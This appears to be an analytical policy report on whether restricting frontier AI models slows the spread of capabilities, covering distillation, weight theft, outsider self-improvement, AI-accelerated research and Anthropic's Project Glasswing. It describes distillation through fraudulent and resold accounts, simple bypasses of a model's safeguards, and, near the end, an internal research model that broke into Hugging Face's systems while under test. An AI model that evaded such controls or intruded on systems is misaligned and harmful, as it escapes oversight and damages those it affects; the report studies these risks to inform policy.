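A rival's release can make a capability available even sooner. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but on April 23 OpenAI put GPT-5.5, which had much of the same ability, on general sale. CAISI later tested both models with their external safeguards turned off. GPT-5.5 scored 2 points lower than Mythos Preview on PortBench and 5 points higher on a set of hacking puzzles. It scored 41%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview, at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

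OpenAI released that model with safeguards and could still have withdrawn it. But Anthropic's restriction could not have delayed the release, because OpenAI built its model and decided to release it independently. Withholding a model may even encourage a rival to release one, since customers who can't buy the best model will look for the next best.

#### Distillation and resold access

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Learning from worked examples can also take far fewer resources than discovering by trial and error how to solve the same problems.

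In February 2026, Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation, saying that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which could easily pass for ordinary use. The evidence comes from the records of Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, and it doesn't show how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. But since Moonshot is one of the accused, its Kimi K3 may not have been developed entirely independently.

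Withholding works better against distillation than against any other route, because nobody can collect answers from a model they can't query. Once the model is on sale, the developer can only make distillation slower and more expensive, for example by limiting each account's usage, closing suspicious accounts, or running classifiers like the ones on Fable 5. These measures have to block most of the traffic to make much difference. If a developer blocked half of the 16 million exchanges, the other 8 million would still be a large training set.

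Anthropic did not sell Claude in China. In the same accusation, the company said the labs got around this by using services that resell access to American models. Such a service spreads its customers' requests over many accounts and mixes them with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic closes one account, the service opens another.

Identity checks can slow this, particularly for models a developer offers only to a few vetted organisations. They are harder to apply to a public product, as Anthropic found when the June 12 order required it to exclude foreign nationals. But a reseller's customers are still subject to the developer's classifiers, and they lose access if the developer withdraws the model.

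#### Theft

Stealing the weights would reduce the lag to almost nothing, because the thief would have the model itself.

The clearest public example of model weights getting out is the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. LLaMA was not a dangerous model, but the case shows the risk of restricting access by choosing who gets a copy. In most restricted releases today, partners use the model on the developer's own servers, so they have no copy to leak.

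In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Ding had legitimate access as an employee, so limits on Google's customers would not have prevented the theft. Information of this kind also helps a competitor train its own models, which stolen model weights do not do directly.

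Restrictions on users do not slow theft, and they may make it more attractive, because a model that nobody can buy is worth more to steal. Preventing theft depends on how well the developer protects its weights and internal systems. Every estimate of the lag in this section would also miss theft, since a government or criminal group that stole a model would have little reason to publish it or submit it for testing.

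## What it takes to build a self-improving system outside the leading labs

To build a self-improving system, an outsider needs a capable model, a method for improving it, and enough chips to run that method. The access premise holds only if the outsider can get all three, and some are much easier to get than others.

### Copies of AlphaEvolve

On May 14, 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs. It published a white paper but did not release the code. A user gives AlphaEvolve a program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies an evaluator, code that automatically scores any version. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the evaluator scores each edited program, and a database stores the promising ones so that later prompts can build on them.

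Google applied AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, to its own infrastructure as well as to open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve made one routine in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Within about a week, the software engineer Asankhaya Sharma published an open-source imitation called OpenEvolve. Sharma tested it on one of the white paper's problems, fitting 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635, and OpenEvolve reached 2.634. In September, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which slightly exceeded AlphaEvolve's figure after trying only about 150 programs. In November, *ThetaEvolve* (Wang et al., 2025) also slightly exceeded it, using an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, which fits on one chip. ThetaEvolve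 can also update the model's weights during the search, which AlphaEvolve did not do.

Keeping the code secret therefore delayed Google's imitators very little, because the idea is simple, the missing parts are ordinary software, and checking a circle packing takes almost no computation. Secrecy would also have done little to delay copies of the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, and their developers mostly released the code anyway.

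But the copies reproduced Google's search method, not the gain it brought in training Gemini. Outsiders don't have the routine that AlphaEvolve sped up, or a training run as large as Gemini's. Cutting training costs by 1% saves $1 million on a $100 million run, but $100 on a $10,000 run.

The methods for training a frontier model are also harder to copy, because they consist of many separate findings that the labs no longer publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR saw Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress and details of its bottlenecks, but could not describe either publicly. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development. An outsider would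 find it hard to hire from a group that small, though it is still too large for any one company to keep a secret for long. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also shows how much a well-funded follower can work out for itself.

### How much AI research current models can do

A search loop is only as good as the edits its model proposes. A model from 2024 was good enough to rewrite a harness. AI research as a whole requires a more capable model, and most of the evidence on how well models do this research comes from the labs that sell the models.

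OpenAI measures how often its agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate doubled over the same period. Some of the gain may come from better choices of task, since staff were learning what to delegate. Udinmwen reports that the agents' abilities are very uneven. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

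People still provide most of the direction. In the six months up to the summer, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI found that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas OpenAI sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

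Anthropic's figures are higher. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the actual gain was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

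Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring judgement. The company chose 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model with these results would be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes, but it could not yet replace the researcher.

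#### From lines of code to research

It takes a model of how research works to get from eight times the code to an estimate of how much more research people do. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard one from economics:

U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has grown, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the resulting growth in what a researcher gets done, assuming AI helps only with code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

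U hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for other work, such as thinking about results. It comes out between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would shift time from coding to other work, so producing eight times the code would require each hour of coding to be more than 20 times as productive. That speed-up would free a great deal of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend most of their day coding, and a fivefold hourly speed-up would be enough.

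The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more code to do the same thing. In an early 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If the factor at Anthropic is 1.8, researchers get about twice as much done as before. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

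#### METR's estimate and the doubts about it

METR's November assessment of Anthropic started from results rather than activity. Its public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time labs began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline starts at almost the same point, so the new speed-up comes on top of that one. But the 2024 acceleration shows that a new training method can speed up progress this much, and METR had no controlled experiment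 to rule out a similar cause for the new speed-up. METR believes non-AI factors probably did contribute in late 2025.

The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. The unreleased models show that it was more than a single jump with Mythos, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not otherwise changed. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the real figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, so the company and its evaluator were closer to agreement than the published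 wording suggested.

METR found that, even at this pace, AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Staff described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers much more than twofold if it has doubled the company's overall pace. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the training methods. AI help speeds up only the methods, so they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, to four to nine times its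 old level. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

Kwa's figures are much lower. Using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that a 2.8-fold speed-up in labour makes research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast, and that a 3.5-fold speed-up would double its pace. The calculations cover different months and define progress differently, but the gap between 3.5 and 10 mostly reflects how little anyone knows about how labour and computing power combine. In both calculations, a shortage of chips prevents much of what faster researchers could otherwise achieve.

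#### A test outside the labs

Independent evidence is less favourable to the models. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with unpublished human papers, described earlier, agents could do little beyond the engineering. In a passage that Salvaggio quotes, the researchers argue that agents cannot "hill-climb their way" to a good set of hypotheses by raising a score step by step. They argue that agents also cannot use this method to decide what evidence would settle a question, or to recognise that an approach has failed and they should start over.

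This can be reconciled with the labs' own results because the agents in the outside experiment worked unattended. Inside a lab, people choose the problem, notice when an agent is stuck, and discard its bad ideas, so an agent that mostly carries out instructions can speed up the work a great deal.

For an outsider, then, a current model can do engineering work quickly but needs good supervision. Outsiders who rely on open-weight models also get this capability later. If those models trail by six to nine months in the relevant skills, the best ones in December 2026 are about as good as the closed models sold between March and June. Claude's share of "led" work at Anthropic rose steeply between February and August, so an outsider may be seeing the same rise, though probably at an early stage, because Anthropic's staff had newer unreleased models and tools built around them. Even so, at that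 rate a few months make a large difference.

### Eight chips or a data centre

Anthropic argues that AI can advance AI research without brilliant ideas, because the field progresses mainly in small steps. Researchers scale something up, see what goes wrong, fix it and repeat. Scaling up takes computing power, and developers outside the leading labs have much less of it.

How much they need depends on the kind of research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining two major open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power behind each. As Scher reports, researchers had developed around half of them with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. Measured as a total, the threshold was about 10^21 arithmetic operations. An H100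 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and real training might reach 40% of that, so eight of them would take:

10^21 ÷ (8 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 310,000 seconds, or about three and a half days

Eight such chips are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but a university department or a small company can buy or rent them. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

Barnett's count treats minor adjustments and major breakthroughs alike, so it doesn't measure how much of the progress came from the half that needed little compute. It also covers innovations that somebody later used successfully in a very large model. A researcher with eight chips would not have known in advance which of the ideas needing little compute would work at that scale. Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, whom Scher cites, have said that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly.

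Small experiments can also understate the value of a new method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important innovations save much more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. The main example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor increases with model size. Suppose a new method saves 5% of the computing power in a small run and 80% in one a thousand times larger. A researcher with eight chips would see only the 5% gain, which could easily be noise, and might drop the method.

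So the two findings are compatible. Small groups can originate many of the improvements that end up in frontier models, but someone with a large cluster has to find out which ones matter. When an outsider publishes an idea, a leading lab may well be the first to benefit.

#### What fewer chips do to the pace of research

Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far computing power limits frontier research, and experts disagree. Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa quotes, gives an idea of what is at stake:

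research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

By this formula, an outside group with the same effective labour as a leading lab but a hundredth of its computing power would do research at 0.13 times the lab's speed. It would need about eight years to do what the lab does in one, or about 43 times the lab's labour to keep up. Cotra's equal weights give a similar result, a tenth of the lab's speed. These estimates are rough, because the formula describes how one lab speeds up, not how two very unequal labs compare.

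Outsiders who rely on AI labour still need chips to run it. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A team of ten working the same way would need $6 million a year for agents, not counting the cost of training models. Open-weight models are cheaper to run, but the outsider then has to divide a small stock of chips between the agents and the experiments they propose.

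The shortage matters much less when experiments are small, as they are for an agent that edits its harness. Ganesan's runs with the Infinity Machine cost about $180 in model use, while training a frontier model to test a new method can cost a million times as much.

### How fast the hardware barrier falls

Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so a lack of computing power that stops outsiders today will not stop them forever. Estimates of the reduction range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 each year.

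The low estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The paper measured how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predict text. The high estimate comes from Aaron Scher's December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which compared newer models with older ones that had similar benchmark scores.

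The table applies both rates to an invented system whose training takes 100,000 chips today.

| | Threefold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total saving after two years | 9 times | 3,600 times |
| Chips needed after one year | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| Chips needed after two years | 11,000 | 28 |
| Time until eight chips are enough | 8.6 years | 2.3 years |

The access premise depends on this number more than on almost anything else. At the low end of the range, the barrier still keeps out almost everyone after two years, and the newcomers are companies with large data centres. At the high end, any determined group could do within two years what only a leading lab can do now.

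The estimates differ partly because they count different things. A follower can use better data, train on a stronger model's answers, and skip dead ends, and a comparison of benchmark scores reflects all of these gains. That makes the high figure more relevant to outsiders than a measure of pretraining alone. But benchmark scores overstate followers' abilities, as the gap between public and private tests of open-weight models showed, and a small model that matches an old large one on a benchmark may be worse at long research tasks. The true figure for the skills that matter in self-improvement is probably well below 60 but could still be well above 3.

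Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that training efficiency improves more slowly at small scales. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found that innovations that help small models as much as large ones could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale. The number of chips needed may therefore fall from 100,000 to 10,000 much faster than from 80 to eight, in which case small groups would be able to build a self-improving system later than the last line of the table suggests.

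AI research assistants, however, could make the number of chips needed fall faster. If they doubled the pace of algorithmic progress from its low-end estimate, the annual reduction in required compute would rise from threefold to ninefold, and the requirement of 100,000 chips would fall to about 1,200 in two years instead of 11,000. But outsiders would benefit only from the methods they learned about or rediscovered, and the labs where AI speeds up research most publish the least about it.

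The table also holds capability fixed at what 100,000 chips can do today. While outsiders catch up to that level, the leading labs use the same efficiency gains, and more chips, to build more capable systems. Their lead doesn't help if today's level is already dangerous, for the reasons given earlier about a leader who pulls away.

### What outsiders can build now

Whether the access premise is true depends on which part of the system improves.

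| Kind of self-improvement | Method | Model | Computing power | Who can do it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rewrites its harness | Published, often with code | Open-weight models are good enough | A laptop and a hosted model, or one server | Individuals and small groups |
| A system retrains an existing open-weight model | Published for narrow tasks | Open-weight models are good enough | From one chip upwards | Universities, start-ups and some individuals |
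| AI speeds up a human team that trains frontier models | Partly secret | The best ones are months ahead of open weights | Large data centres | The leading labs and a few well-funded followers |
| An AI designs and trains its successor without people | Unknown | None is capable of it yet | Probably a large data centre at first | Nobody |

Withholding frontier models cannot prevent outsiders from building a system that improves its own harness, because the method, the code and adequate models are all available for download. The weights they start from limit their gains, and under the assumptions of *Audit the Scaffold* those gains eventually level off. But whenever a company releases a better open-weight model, outsiders can put it in their existing harness. Their system therefore keeps improving in steps, at a pace set largely by companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

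Outside the leading labs, a system can improve itself at narrow skills by retraining an open-weight model, but this is unproven for general skills. ThetaEvolve showed that a system can usefully update a small model's weights during a search, and the method in *SIA* also changes the harness. Both work on tasks that can be scored automatically. Nobody outside the labs has shown that a loop like this makes a model generally more capable, round after round, and the evidence on scale suggests that small experiments would miss some of the most valuable improvements.

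Outside the leading labs, only the handful of companies that own or rent enough chips can train frontier models, and they don't need a leading lab's permission or its model. Restrictions on ordinary users affect these companies only by denying them a somewhat better research assistant. In Greenblatt's formula, an assistant that doubles the effective labour of a company behind the leading labs makes its research about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the company's chips would speed up its research almost as much, and restricting access to the model wouldn't prevent it from getting more chips.

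## What a delay buys and who benefits

A restriction that only delays access to a capability can still be worth having, depending on whom it delays and what everyone does in the meantime. A well-funded criminal group may find another way to get the capability within months, while the volunteers who maintain widely used software wait far longer. The restriction would then hold back the people who repair software more than the people who attack it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this happens and what follows.

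### Who waits longest

Commey considers a capability with both harmful and protective uses, such as finding flaws in software, and three groups who might use it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute if they can't get this one. Opportunistic adversaries would misuse it if it were easy to get but won't go to much trouble for it. Defenders are the many separate people and organisations that protect software and networks.

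If the developer restricts its model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each obtain a substitute at a random time, through any of the routes described earlier. The chance of success per month is constant, so the share of a group still waiting after t years is e^(−rate × t). In the baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, which is about 13 months for adversaries and 17 for defenders.

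If the developer publishes the weights instead, everyone has the capability immediately. After t years, this has made no difference to people who would have found a substitute by then, so what release adds for each group is the share that would still be waiting:

| Time after the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
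| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 | Nearly 1 |

Commey also adds up each group's access over time, counting later years for less, and proves that restriction gives adversaries more of this discounted access than defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, adversaries get 2.09 years' worth on average and defenders 1.90, an advantage of a little over two months. With the same substitution rates, a defender still finds a substitute before an adversary does about 42% of the time.

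Even so, the developer shouldn't necessarily publish the weights, mainly because opportunists would gain access too. Suppose that a unit of capability lets sophisticated adversaries do as much harm as it lets defenders prevent. After one year, release prevents 0.50 units of harm and causes 0.39, a net benefit of 0.11. If opportunists cause more than 0.11 units of harm with their new access, release makes things worse.

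Other factors can outweigh the defenders' longer wait. In the baseline, the capability is slightly more useful to an adversary (1.10) than to a defender (0.95). With those values, release helps adversaries more than defenders over any period shorter than about seven months, and helps defenders more over longer periods. Nobody can recall published weights, and Commey counts this as a separate drawback of release.

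In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey derives a threshold for the adversaries' rate. Above it, release is better than control, because adversaries will soon have the capability under either policy. The threshold is:

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate, and θ is how much worse release would be than control if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by all the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so control is better only if adversaries would take nearly three years or longer, on average, to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, the threshold is 3.15 a year, and control is better even if they would take only four months.

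The threshold exists only if θ lies between 0 and 1. Severe opportunistic misuse can make control the better policy no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, and large benefits from open access can make release better even if those adversaries find substitutes very slowly.

### A head start for selected defenders

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. This head start is useful only if the defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as:

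P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The defenders turn access into working protection at rate μ, the adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years. The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed, and the bracket is the chance that somebody finishes before it does. With μ at 2 a year, λ at 0.95 and a window of half a year:

2 / 2.95 × (1 − e^(−1.475)) = 0.68 × 0.77 ≈ 0.52

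The selected defenders therefore have about an even chance of a useful head start. The table shows how the chance changes with other values. In the last row, an example from Commey, even an unlimited window would give defenders only an 11% chance.

| Average time to deploy protection | Adversaries' average wait | Window | Chance of a useful head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 months | 6 months | 52% |
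| 6 months | 13 months | 1 year | 64% |
| 3 months | 13 months | 6 months | 74% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 43% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |

In this example, doubling the speed of deployment helps more than doubling the window. A developer that wants its restriction to protect people might therefore do better to pay for repairs than to hold the model back another six months.

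Commey's fuller version compares four policies and assumes that harm rises disproportionately as adversaries pull ahead of defenders. In the baseline, a defender-first window ranks first, open weights with default safeguards second, controlled access third, and open weights with minimal restrictions last. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey doesn't recommend that length because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

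The ranking changes easily when the inputs change. Across 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations, almost level with safeguarded open weights.

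Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. It was the best policy in 38.2% of the combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the highest quarter of its range, but in only 2.5% of those where it was in the lowest quarter. Safeguarded open weights do better when many independent defenders each add protection that a central team could not. The safeguards are worth having even though a skilled attacker can remove them, because they deter some opportunists.

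All the inputs are illustrative, and Commey lists the quantities nobody has measured, starting with how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute. The lag between closed and open-weight models is only a rough guide, because it doesn't account for theft or differences in hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3.

The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. An open-weight release violates the first assumption because it reaches both groups on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, the adversaries' advantage comes from theft, better hardware or quicker use of the same release, and may be smaller than the baseline rates imply.

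### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a defender-first approach with Mythos Preview. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries and sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

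The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency with access to Mythos, was using the model for cyberattacks rather than defence.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

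Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and repairs could not keep up with the flaws it found. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then must design and release a patch. By the time of the update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic expected more patches soon because many reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

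Anthropic's public dashboard shows how the backlog developed. A message archived by Openwall (2026), a computer security project, preserves the May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
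| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. Maintainers released 532 patches in 164 days. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an independent check describe flaws that aren't real. But a released patch protects only the users who install it.

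Critics outside Anthropic consider the results worse than the dashboard suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference between 217 and 629 to two measures on Anthropic's site. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in the public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied. The larger number better measures how many flaws have a patch. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

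Maintainers face a burden under either count. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs use, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service and rated another six low severity. Anthropic launched the service in October for projects that ask for it, including some that want unchecked findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) still describes human checking as the bottleneck.

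Companies that repair their own code work much faster. Business customers used an Anthropic security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public. For these companies, having staff who could change the code mattered more than having the most capable model.

#### When the head start ended

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already gone on sale, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. The first comparable open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights were public by early September, about five months after the announcement.

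Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

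Five months was plenty for Mozilla but too short for most of the open-source flaws, since 88% of those reported still had no known patch two months after GLM-5.3 became available. A company with a security team can have enough time while a volunteer who maintains software that the company uses has far too little. Commey's single deployment rate does not capture this difference.

The unpatched flaws have not yet led to a visible wave of attacks. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6 and thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is some evidence that the danger is smaller than Anthropic feared, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

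Other people are also increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so discoveries stay private for less time. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. As in Commey's formula, the reasoning is that waiting protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. But the change gives overloaded maintainers less time. Anthropic promises to include a patch or a workaround where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

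### Using the time to prepare

Defenders can use a delay to repair individual flaws and to adopt other measures Anthropic recommends, such as secure default settings, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and thorough logs. These measures limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. Shorter patch cycles would help with every later model too.

Part of the preparation is building institutions. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and ranks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on repairs or harm prevented. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source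 projects. If checking is the bottleneck, this kind of filtering could help more than finding flaws faster.

It is less certain that people will use a delay this way. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic has since published much more, but nobody outside the partner companies can measure how much safer their software has become. Commey warns that without records of what defenders deployed and when, people can't distinguish a real head start from privileged access that never protected anyone.

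The developer benefits from the restriction in either case. Controlled access brings in subscription revenue, keeps customers dependent on the company and gives it data about how they use the model. A developer may therefore restrict its model longer than is good for society. Commey also finds that a company can gain from releasing weights too freely if its model becomes the industry standard and the harm from misuse falls on others.

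Restrictions can also obstruct defenders in an emergency. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's response team used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The team first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the sensitive logs inside the company. One incident can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own in reserve, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

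Preparation works best when the developer gives defenders access early, somebody pays for the repairs, and the restriction has exceptions that work in an emergency. Glasswing met the first condition for about 200 organisations, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

### Preparing for a system that keeps improving

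Patching helps against misuse because once users install an update, no attacker, however capable, can exploit the flaw it repairs. But a self-improving system could keep finding flaws that earlier models had missed, or ways of causing harm that don't depend on software flaws, so defenders could never finish their work.

In Commey's model, an adversary who obtains a substitute gains a fixed amount of capability. If that capability instead grew at a constant rate, doubling in less than about two years, and harm grew in proportion, future harm would grow faster than the baseline discount rate of 0.35 shrank it. Total discounted harm would be infinite, and the model could no longer rank the policies. Real growth would level off eventually, but the ranking would then depend heavily on when, which nobody knows.

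Loss of control doesn't fit Commey's model well either. Most of the harm in that model comes from people who obtain a capability and misuse it, whereas a self-improving system could cause harm while its own developer was running it. The Hugging Face intrusion was a small-scale example in which no adversary had obtained a capability. OpenAI's investigation found that the intrusion was mainly the work of one of its own internal research models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards. Commey's model can include a one-off cost for catastrophes under controlled access, but the analyst has to supply the figure.

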